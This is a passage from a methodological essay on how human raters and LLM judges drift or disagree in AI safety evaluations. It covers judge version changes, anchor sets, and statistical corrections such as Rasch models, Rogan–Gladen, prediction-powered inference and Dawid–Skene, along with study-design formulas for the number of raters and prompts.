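This instability limits how long an evaluator can use an old estimate of a rater's severity. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) studied statistical corrections for rater severity in a clinical skills examination for American doctors. The corrections could become much less useful over several months, and in some cases they became counterproductive.

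Drift can nevertheless have little effect on a final result. In *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the scoring company Measurement Inc., the company's raters became slightly stricter on short English answers and moderately more lenient on some essay traits. Together, these changes moved students' scores by less than one point, on scales that span 432 to 582 points. Drift may affect a safety result more than an exam score, which often combines many questions, some of them multiple choice. When a safety effect is the difference between two flag rates, a drift of 3 percentage points between the two sets of ratings changes the measured effect by the same amount.

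Examiners also usually have a detailed mark scheme, formal training and a senior examiner who checks their work, while many crowd workers who rate safety have only a page of instructions. Experience seems to help raters stay consistent. Meadows and Billington describe a study of people judging school drama performances over a month, in which the novices' severity changed nearly four times as much as the experts'. But many safety verdicts are easy, and a rater whose standard drifts will still flag working instructions for a bomb.

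The direction of drift also varied across the examination studies. In one study, raters of history papers were stricter on the second day than on the first, whereas the English markers became more lenient. An evaluator therefore has to measure drift in each study rather than subtract a standard allowance for it.

Telling raters that they have drifted may not correct the drift either. Meadows and Billington report that some examiners who were lenient at an early check were severe at a later one, possibly because they had overcorrected. Hoskens and Wilson tried to compare feedback with a control condition, but the comparison failed, apparently because it was contaminated by the team leaders who passed on the feedback.

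### When earlier responses change the standard

A rater's standard can also shift within a single sitting. Examiners tend to mark an average essay lower after several good ones than after several poor ones, which researchers call a contrast effect. In one study, raters talked aloud as they marked and often compared an essay with the one before it.

In safety testing, a contrast effect could favour whichever model raters rate second. If they spend a morning reading an old model's dangerous answers and then move to a new model, its mildly worrying answers may seem acceptable by comparison.

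Attempts to train examiners out of contrast effects have mostly failed. Researchers warned them about the effect, asked them to sort essays into groups before grading, and gave them model essays to refer to, but none of these removed it. The evidence is mixed on whether the effect fades after an examiner has marked many essays.

Raters may also change their criteria deliberately as they see new cases. Suppose a policy bans "instructions for drug use", and a rater flags the first ten answers that explain how to inject more safely. At the eleventh, the rater decides that this is medical advice, and passes it and every later one like it. The later ratings may be better, but the first ten answers remain flagged under a rule the rater has abandoned. If those ten came mostly from one model, that model looks less safe than it should.

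To keep raters' standards from shifting over time, an evaluator can let them discuss their disagreements on a pilot set, write their decisions into the rating policy, and then start the ratings that count. If the policy has to change later, someone needs to rate the earlier responses again.

### Repeated runs of an LLM judge

LLM judges don't get tired, but most generate text partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same response. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight judges rate the same material three times with identical prompts and settings. The tasks included deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source article and choosing the better of two chatbot conversations from MT-Bench.

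The table gives each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and its accuracy on the summaries. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, measured against human labels.

| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
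| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. But its accuracy on the summaries had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between runs, and even Llama's was only 2.1 points. Many individual verdicts changed, but the changes largely cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

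Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend a majority vote over several runs, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. They advise against switching off random sampling because accuracy fell for all three judges without it. This is weak evidence of harm, since the falls were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the usual difference between two runs. The judges were also fairly small models doing tasks unrelated to safety, and the newer ones were more consistent.

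Haldar and Hockenmaier add that existing benchmarks with human labels don't include repeat ratings by the same person. Without repeat ratings, nobody can tell whether an LLM judge that changes its rating on a given share of responses is more or less consistent than the people it replaces.

### New versions of a judge

Replacing a judge with a newer version can shift every score at once. Sunkavalli audited LLM essay graders, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, and both models in each pair scored the same Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000.

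| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they had no common direction, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. Someone tracking students' progress who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between terms would have seen a fall of 133 points even if the students' writing had not changed.

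By comparison, random sampling hardly affected severity. When Sunkavalli switched it off, no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points.

Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement with human scores. However, agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. An evaluator still shouldn't rely on agreement to detect an update, because it barely changed in the Llama pair even though the average score fell by 71 points. The older Llama scored essays 30 points above the human average and the newer one 40 points below it, so agreement probably stayed similar because both were about equally far from the human scores.

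Two safety judges can also agree with experts equally often while making opposite mistakes. If the old judge wrongly passes 3% of all responses, the new judge wrongly flags 3%, and neither makes other errors, updating the judge raises the flag rate by 6 points.

The audit used essays rather than safety tests. It also accessed every judge model through one cloud platform, so a change in how the platform runs the models could account for part of each shift. An evaluator who uses such a platform is still affected by the whole shift, whatever its cause.

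### Silent updates, retired judges and revised rubrics

A company can change the model behind a judge, or the software that runs it, without changing the judge's name or telling users. To catch this, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection, with random sampling switched off. Sunkavalli reports no silent change in any judge's scores, but the collection period was short.

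The checks did catch the loss of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, the provider stopped offering it to accounts like Sunkavalli's, and all 12 requests failed. Its Portuguese scores were complete, but it never scored the English essays. A safety team that loses a judge this way can keep its old results but can't use that judge to score the next model.

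Changing the rubric can have as large an effect as changing the judge. Sunkavalli asked 11 judges for a single overall score instead of five scores for different skills. The resulting change in severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge, so an evaluator can't measure the effect of a new rubric on one judge and apply the result to another.

### Rating old responses again

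The most direct remedy is to rate the old model's responses again, alongside the new model's. State testing programmes in the United States have done the same. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide reading and writing assessment in which raters rescored the first year's test before analysts put the two years on one scale.

For a safety test, the procedure would be:

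1. Save every response from the old model word for word, together with its prompt and the original rating.
2. Give the new model the same prompts.
3. Remove model names and dates, and put both sets of responses in one pool.
4. Have the current raters judge the whole pool under the current rubric.
5. Calculate the safety effect from these new ratings only.
6. Compare the old model's new ratings with its original ones to estimate the drift.

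In the spring and autumn example, the fifth step gives an effect of 0 points and the sixth gives a drift of −3.

Rating both models' responses at once roughly doubles the number of ratings, which matters much more for clinicians than for an LLM judge. It also measures the effect by the autumn standard alone. If the old model gave more borderline responses than the new one, strict spring raters would have found a larger gap than lenient autumn raters do, and neither result is necessarily wrong. This method also doesn't help if the current raters misread one model's style.

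Human raters may also remember responses and repeat their earlier verdicts, which would hide drift. Using new raters avoids this, but then the sixth step measures the difference between two groups of raters as well as any change over time.

### Mixing the order

A large study can take weeks, so raters' standards may drift between the first response and the last. Putting the responses in random order spreads this drift over both models. It also balances contrast effects, since each model's responses will on average follow the same mixture of good and bad ones. The evaluator should randomize the order separately for each rater and check that every day's batch contains equal numbers of responses from both models.

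Mixing the two models' responses in random order keeps a shift in the raters' standard from biasing the comparison between the models, but the shift can still change each model's measured rate. A panel that reads many horrifying responses may flag fewer mild ones from either model. Mixing also requires having both sets of responses at the same time, so it can't fix a comparison with old ratings unless someone rates the old responses again.

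### Anchor sets

A check that takes less work is to have raters judge the same fixed set of responses, called an anchor set, at every date. If the share they flag changes, their standard has changed. Sunkavalli tested this by comparing two versions of a judge on a random sample of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100.

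Small anchor sets work because each essay is compared with itself, which removes the differences in quality between essays. The standard error of the estimated shift is the standard deviation of the changes in individual essays' scores divided by the square root of the number of essays. Those standard deviations ranged from 47 to 104 points, so 20 essays gave a standard error of 11 to 23 points.

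Safety verdicts usually need a larger set, because a yes/no answer contains less information and a small shift can matter. With m responses, the standard error is

√[(c − d²) / m]

where c is the share of verdicts that change and d is the net shift. In the worked example, suppose raters change 4% of verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and 1% the other way. Then c is 0.05 and d is 0.03. An anchor set of 100 responses has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it would usually miss the 3-point drift. An evaluator needs about 430 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

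Most of those 430 responses don't help measure the shift, because raters never change their ratings of plain refusals or obviously dangerous answers. If all the changes occur in the 20% of responses that are borderline, an anchor set of about 80 borderline responses would work just as well. The evaluator would see a 15-point shift in that set and multiply it by 0.20 to get the 3-point shift in the whole test. An anchor set of easy cases could show no shift even while the test results drifted.

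Anchor sets also go out of date. An updated judge might score a 2025 model's short refusals as before but become more lenient towards a newer model's long, qualified answers, and a set containing only the older responses would miss the change. Evaluators can add recent responses at each date while keeping enough old ones to compare scores across dates. They should also keep the set private, because a judge trained on published anchors and their labels could reproduce those labels without applying the same standard to other responses.

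### Freezing the judge

With an LLM judge, an evaluator can try to prevent drift instead of measuring it, by using a dated version rather than a name that always points to the latest model, and by saving the exact instructions, settings and scoring rule. The provider can still retire a dated version. That risk is lower with an open-weight judge, because the evaluator can keep a copy of the model and the software that runs it.

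If a provider announces that it will retire a judge model, the evaluator should run the old and new judges on the same responses while both are available. Sunkavalli simulated this for the change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, using 100 human-scored essays to calibrate each version. On average, this removed almost all of the false 133-point fall, although a single calibration was typically off by about 7 points. If the judge disappears without warning, the evaluator has to rate all the saved responses again with the new one.

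Freezing a judge preserves its existing errors, and its error rates can still change when the models it rates change. Suppose a judge from 2025 catches 90% of unsafe answers from a 2025 model, but only 60% from a newer model that hides harmful details in long, polite explanations. If 10% of each model's answers are unsafe and the judge never flags a safe one, the flag rate falls from 9% to 6%. The developer again sees a 3-point improvement, although the newer model is no safer and the judge is unchanged. To detect this, the evaluator needs new human labels on the newer model's answers, including a sample of those the judge passed.

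## Can rater effects be removed after the ratings are in?

Statistical corrections can remove some rater error after the ratings are collected, which is often when evaluators first discover the problem. Each correction needs data that the evaluator may not have, such as several raters' scores for the same responses or a sample with trusted human labels.

### Adjusting scores for severity

The many-facet Rasch model, which produced the severity estimates for the DICES raters, comes from educational testing. Its formula is:

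log-odds of the higher of two adjacent ratings = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity − threshold

The threshold is how hard it is to reach that rating from the one below. Suppose a response's quality is 1 more than the sum of the difficulty and the threshold. A rater of average severity (0) then gives the higher rating 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 gives it 50% of the time.

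The Rasch model requires some overlap in the responses that raters score. Suppose one rater scores model A's responses and another scores model B's, but both also score 100 extra responses. If the first rater is harsher on those 100, the Rasch model corrects the gap between A and B by a similar amount. This correction is most useful when raters have scored different responses, because differences in severity largely cancel when they have scored the same ones.

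Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to ratings from OpenAI's published summarization research. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people and language models trained in different ways. T5 ranked first among the language models by raw average, and the best model trained with human feedback ranked third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other sources, including people. The paper concludes that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

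The study's design makes that explanation doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered all 19 averages by similar amounts. The new ranking may instead come from how the researchers fitted their statistical model. They couldn't estimate a single model that included the source of the summary, so they fitted a separate one for each source, and quality scores from different models may not be comparable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

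Their estimates of a rater's severity also varied from source to source. Some of that variation is noise from small samples, but some could be a rater-by-model interaction. The standard Rasch model doesn't remove such an interaction because it gives each rater only one severity. Like generalizability theory, it also can't detect an error that all the raters share.

### Estimating model and grader effects together

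Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a regression framework that includes the interaction. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their regression predicts a position on a continuous scale, which estimated cutpoints divide into the possible scores:

position = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

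In one worked example, a fictional researcher named Florence has to choose between two language models. Both models answer the same 50 questions, and Florence and an autograder each score all 100 answers from 1 to 10. A regression on these scores shows that the autograder gives lower scores than Florence and that model A gets higher scores than model B. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero, so Florence can choose model A while knowing that the autograder is harsher than she is.

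Florence then worries that the autograder favours model A, because both come from the same family. She adds a second autograder from model B's family and includes the grader-by-model effect. The first autograder scores model A above the baseline and the second scores it below, which suggests self-preference. But some of the intervals overlap, so she would need more data to be sure.

The regression can also show why graders disagree. In another example, most of the disagreement is a difference in severity, which would cancel in a comparison of the two models. Krippendorff's alpha is below zero at first, which suggests no agreement at all, but it rises substantially when Florence subtracts each grader's average effect and recalculates it.

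All of these data are simulated, as are the examples in the 2026 version of the paper, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show what the method can do when its assumptions hold, but not how biased real autograders are.

The published equation gives the grader-by-model effect a separate value for every pairing of grader and model, so these values alone could account for the whole difference between the models. The ratings can't determine how much of the difference belongs to the model effect and how much to the pairings, so the split depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. It is safer to add the terms together and compare the models under each grader separately.

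Finding an interaction doesn't remove it. If Florence's scores show a gap of 1 point and an autograder's show a gap of 2, the regression can show that the gaps differ but not which is correct. Florence can call the extra point bias only if she treats her own scores as the standard.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, does take human labels as the standard. It reverses the formula for the flagged rate:

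true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, a rater with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flagged 12.5% of model A's responses and 8.75% of model B's. For model A, the correction gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%. For model B, it gives 5%. These are the true rates, so the gap between the models goes from 3.75 percentage points back to 5.

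In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here f is the fraction of the n responses that were flagged, t is the corrected fraction, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator has human labels for m₀ safe responses and m₁ unsafe ones.

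Suppose a judge rates 5,000 of model A's responses, and people label 100 safe and 100 unsafe ones. The standard error is 0.5 points for the flagged rate but 2.7 points for the corrected rate. About nine-tenths of the corrected rate's variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labelling more safe responses would help most. The error also grows quickly as the correction's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) shrinks. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.75, the denominator is 0.25 and the standard error is 16 points.

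When harm is rare, the formula can give impossible negative rates. If this rater flagged only 4% of a model's responses, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one film catalogue from only three labelled items, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction can't recover those defects, since a flagged rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less.

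Estimating one sensitivity and one specificity for all the models requires fewer labels, but it leaves differential error in place. In the earlier case, the rater's specificity was 0.95 on model A and 0.90 on model B. The true rates were 10% and 5%, but the rater flagged 12.5% and 13.5%. Pooling the two models' responses gives a specificity of about 0.924, which corrects the rates to 6.8% for A and 8.2% for B. Model B, the safer one, still looks less safe, and the false gap has grown from 1 point to 1.4. A shared correction divides every gap by the same number, so it cannot reverse a gap that is in the wrong direction.

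Error rates can also differ by topic. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automatic evaluator against human labels and found that it missed 33% of successful jailbreaks about biology but only 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. Suppose two models each give unsafe responses 10% of the time, the first only on biology and the second only on cyberattacks. With no false alarms, the evaluator would flag 6.7% of the first model's responses and 8.9% of the second's. Dividing both rates by one pooled sensitivity would still make the first model look about a quarter safer.

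### Using a random sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge rates every response, and people label a random sample of them. The evaluator then subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from its rate on the full set:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses − (judge's rate − human rate) in the sample

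The next table applies this to the two models with unequal specificity. The judge rates 5,000 responses from each model, and people label 200 from each.

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, all responses | 12.5% | 13.5% | −1 point |
| Judge, labelled sample | 14% | 13% | 1 point |
| People, labelled sample | 11% | 4.5% | 6.5 points |
| Corrected rate | 9.5% | 5% | 4.5 points |

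The correction restores the right order because each model has its own labels. It also improves on the human labels alone. The sample from model A happened to contain a higher share of responses flagged by the judge than the full set, 14% against 12.5%, so the correction lowers the human figure by 1.5 points.

A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts by how closely they track the human labels. If the verdicts are nearly random, their weight falls towards zero and the evaluator is left with the human labels alone, which is much safer than using a correction that divides by a number close to zero.

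In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the methods for yes/no verdicts and prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The table applies their formulas to model A, where people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses and the judge rated 5,000.

| Estimate of model A's unsafe rate | Average result | Standard error |
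|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.5% | 0.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 10% | 2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 10% | 2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 10% | 1.6 points |

Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge and using the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 93% when the true rate is 10%, and about 99% when it is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini did meet the requirement on another benchmark.

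With PPI++, the 200 human labels give about the same precision as 360 would alone. For the comparison of models A and B, PPI++ would lower the standard error of the gap from 2.6 points with human labels alone to 2.1, so a true gap of 5 points would typically have a z value of 2.4 instead of 1.9. A much larger saving may be impossible for the newest models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

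Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when unsafe responses are more or less common in the labelled set than in the test set, whereas prediction-powered inference can then be biased. An evaluator can therefore use Rogan–Gladen with an old set of labels, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new responses, and these often change from one model to another. When comparing models, it is safer to label a fresh random sample of each model's responses.

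In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the methods on exam questions with known answers. LLM judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct or incorrect. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
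| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 on Gemma's answers, barely above the 1 expected by chance, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's. The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models more than doubled the error. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

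In the mathematics results, correcting for the judge's errors with the same error rates for both models produced a significant gap between two models that were almost equally good. This happened even though the judge's accuracy on the two models did not differ significantly, so the lack of a significant difference is not enough to justify sharing the error rates. When the judge is poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than searching for a better formula.

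### Choosing which responses people label

If harm is rare, a random sample of 200 responses may contain only two or three unsafe ones. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the evaluator label some kinds of response more often than others. Each response gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

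The second part applies only to responses that people labelled. Suppose people label half of the responses that the judge flagged and one in 20 of those it passed, and the prediction is the judge's verdict (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). If they find an unsafe response among the passed ones, its corrected value is 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.05 = 20, because it also represents about 19 similar misses that nobody checked. A value of 20 makes no sense for a single response, but the average over all responses is right.

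The method works however biased the judge is. As Baumann and colleagues explain, it requires only that the evaluator knows each response's chance of being selected for human review and that no chance is zero. If people read only the flagged responses, the unflagged ones have no chance of selection, and no formula can recover the cases the judge missed. The evaluator also can't choose interesting cases by hand, because their chances of selection would be unknown.

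Most of this work assumes that the evaluator fixes the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings where earlier votes determine which two models people compare next.

The human labels may contain errors too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, study the common case where ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert reviews part of it. They apply the correction twice, first to the annotators' labels using the expert's decisions, then to the automatic labels using the corrected ones. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The expert can concentrate on responses where the annotators disagreed, but has to review some where they agreed, because both may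 have made the same mistake.

### Judges without human labels

A panel of judges may remove the need for human labels. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates without knowing any right answers. It assumes that every response belongs to a hidden class, such as safe or unsafe, and that each rater has a fixed chance of confusing one class with another. The method starts with a rough guess at the classes, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then revises the classes, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

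This works if raters make their mistakes independently, given a response's true class. Suppose two of three judges mistake model A's long, cautious refusals for harmful answers, and the third judge doesn't. Because the two agree, the method estimates that they are accurate and that the third judge misses harmful responses. It therefore gives less weight to the only correct judge.

Kohli tested how independent LLM judges are, using nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

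k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

On these items, a majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, the best single judge 71.8%, and the Dawid–Skene method 70.7%. On another dataset, Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote by 0.8 points but did worse than the best judge. Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different families.

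Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. An evaluator who sends only disputed responses to human reviewers would miss those errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of a panel's uncertainty, based on how evenly its votes split, is zero for any unanimous verdict, even a wrong one.

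These tasks weren't about safety, but Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety data, where their ten open-weight judges were worth about three independent ones and the errors of three frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.60. Ignoring such shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look significant. In one of their examples, ten judges each compared 100 pairs of responses. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a z value of 2.03, just above the usual threshold, but treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52.

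For a safety effect, it matters most whether judges share a leaning towards one model. In the earlier worked example, one judge's leaning gave the gap a standard error of at least 4.2 points. Using nine judges would reduce that to 1.4 points if their leanings were independent, but only to 2.9 if their leanings were as strongly correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges.

Dawid–Skene has another weakness when harm is a matter of degree. *AGORA* (2026) shows that a model with a few fixed classes cannot be correct if the true quality of responses varies continuously. With more data, its estimates converge on the best approximation those classes allow, which still differs from the truth.

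More complex methods try to estimate and correct for the errors raters share, but they need some trusted labels to tell a shared error from a correct consensus. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to choose the voting method. On eight sets of factual claims, their selection procedure chose a plain majority vote every time.

### What no analysis can repair

If no rater scored both models, the ratings alone can't separate the raters' severity from the models' safety. Software may still report an adjusted effect, but that effect depends on an assumption, such as that the two groups of raters are equally severe. Having many raters for each model helps if the evaluator assigned them at random, because harsh and lenient raters then tend to balance out. Otherwise the only solution is to collect new ratings from someone who rates both models' responses.

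Without any trusted human labels, an evaluator can't tell how much of a gap comes from the judge's errors, but can calculate how large those errors would need to be to produce all of it. In the example with flagged rates of 12.5% and 8.75%, suppose both models were unsafe 5% of the time and the judge's sensitivity was 0.80 on both. A specificity of 0.91 on model A and 0.95 on model B would then produce the whole gap. A difference that small is plausible for many judges, so the result is fragile, but the evaluator can't tell from this calculation whether the judge has those error rates.

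Rater effects are hardest to remove when experts disagree about the right labels. Chew and Williams define the truth as the label that a particular review procedure would assign, and say that treating that label as an objective fact requires a further assumption. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise separate errors in applying a definition of harm from disputes about the definition.

Suppose 5% of each model's responses are clearly dangerous, and another 4% of model A's responses and 1% of model B's give practical advice on safer drug use. A strict grader would label 9% of A's responses and 6% of B's unsafe, while a harm-reduction specialist would label 5% of each unsafe. A perfect correction based on the strict grader's labels would give a 3-point gap between the models, and one based on the specialist's labels would give no gap.

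## How many prompts, raters and repeated ratings does a comparison need?

Suppose an evaluator can pay for 2,000 ratings of each model's responses. One rater could judge both models on 2,000 prompts, or 20 raters could all judge them on the same 100 prompts. The earlier formula for the variance of a difference, with P prompts and R raters, shows which design is more precise:

variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²(model×prompt)/P + σ²(model×rater)/R + σ²(residual)/(P×R)]

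The table uses the same invented variance components as before: 0.04 for model×prompt, 0.0009 for model×rater and 0.06 for the residual. The detectable effect is the true gap that would be statistically significant in 80% of studies. It is about 2.8 times the standard error when the evaluator knows the components, and more when the evaluator has to estimate them from the same ratings.

| Raters | Prompts | Standard error | Detectable effect, components known | Detectable effect, components estimated |
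|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4.4 points | 12 points | No estimate possible |
| 4 | 500 | 2.6 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 7 | 286 | 2.4 points | 7 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 100 | 3.1 points | 9 points | 9 points |

With one rater, nearly all the error comes from that rater's leaning towards one model. With 20 raters the leanings mostly average out, but the result depends heavily on which 100 prompts the evaluator happened to choose. The best number of raters for this kind of design is roughly

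R = √[ratings per model × σ²(model×rater) / σ²(model×prompt)]

which is √(2,000 × 0.0009 / 0.04), or 6.7.

The figures in the fourth column are too optimistic for small panels. Four raters give only four estimates of the difference between the models, one per rater, and these can be similar by chance even when raters in general disagree. A proper test allows for this by using a z value of about 2.5 instead of 1.96, which raises the smallest detectable effect from 7 points to 9.

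Even with unlimited prompts, an evaluator needs at least about (4 × s / effect)² raters, where s is the standard deviation of raters' leanings. If s is 3 points, detecting a 5-point effect takes at least six raters, and detecting a 1.67-point gap, like the one between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, takes about 50. If s is only 1 point, six raters could be enough to detect the 1.67-point gap.

Radiologists plan studies this way when they compare two kinds of scan. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, took their variance estimates from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They used these estimates to calculate how many patients a new study would need to detect a difference of 0.05 in accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would need 170 patients with six radiologists and 213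 with five. With three, even 2,000 would be too few. They recommend at least four radiologists for a conclusion about radiologists in general. With fewer, they would treat the radiologists as fixed, which limits the conclusion to those who took part.

AI evaluators often choose sample sizes without accounting for variation between raters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that it needed 796 observations per condition to detect a difference between 50% and 57%. The calculation assumed independent observations, and the study used it only as a rough guide. If one judge rated every response and its bias in each condition had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the chance of detecting that difference would be about 30% instead of 80%. The loss might be smaller in this study because the same model wrote both sets of responses, which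 gives a judge less reason to favor one set.

### Giving each rater different prompts

The 20 raters in the table don't all have to judge the same 100 prompts. If each takes a different 100 and rates both models' responses to them, the study covers 2,000 prompts. Each rater still judges 200 responses and the total cost of rating is the same, but the standard error falls from 3.1 points to 1.4:

variance of the difference = 2 × [0.04/2,000 + 0.0009/20 + 0.06/2,000] = 0.00019

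The detectable effect is then about 4 points, which is better than any design in the table.

Each rater still has to judge both models. With 20 raters for model A and a different 20 for model B, the standard error would be 2.1 points.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) found support for both parts of this design in translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, they collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and drew many smaller simulated studies from them. They then estimated the probability that all of one study's significant differences would point the same way in a repeat. For English to German, having one rater judge every system's translation of a document roughly doubled that probability, compared with assigning translations freely. Rating a full set of documents once also gave more stable rankings than rating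 half as many documents twice.

Riley and colleagues also recommend giving raters equal shares of the work, but their evidence is mixed. Equal shares helped for English to German translation, while very unequal shares worked better for English to Chinese. The English to Chinese raters disagreed more about individual documents but less about the overall ranking.

### When several ratings per response are worth the cost

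Another group at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology seems to recommend the opposite. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

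The best split depended on the metric. The table shows the smallest budget at which each metric detected a difference, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

| Data the simulation imitated | Accuracy against the majority vote | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| DICES safety ratings | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
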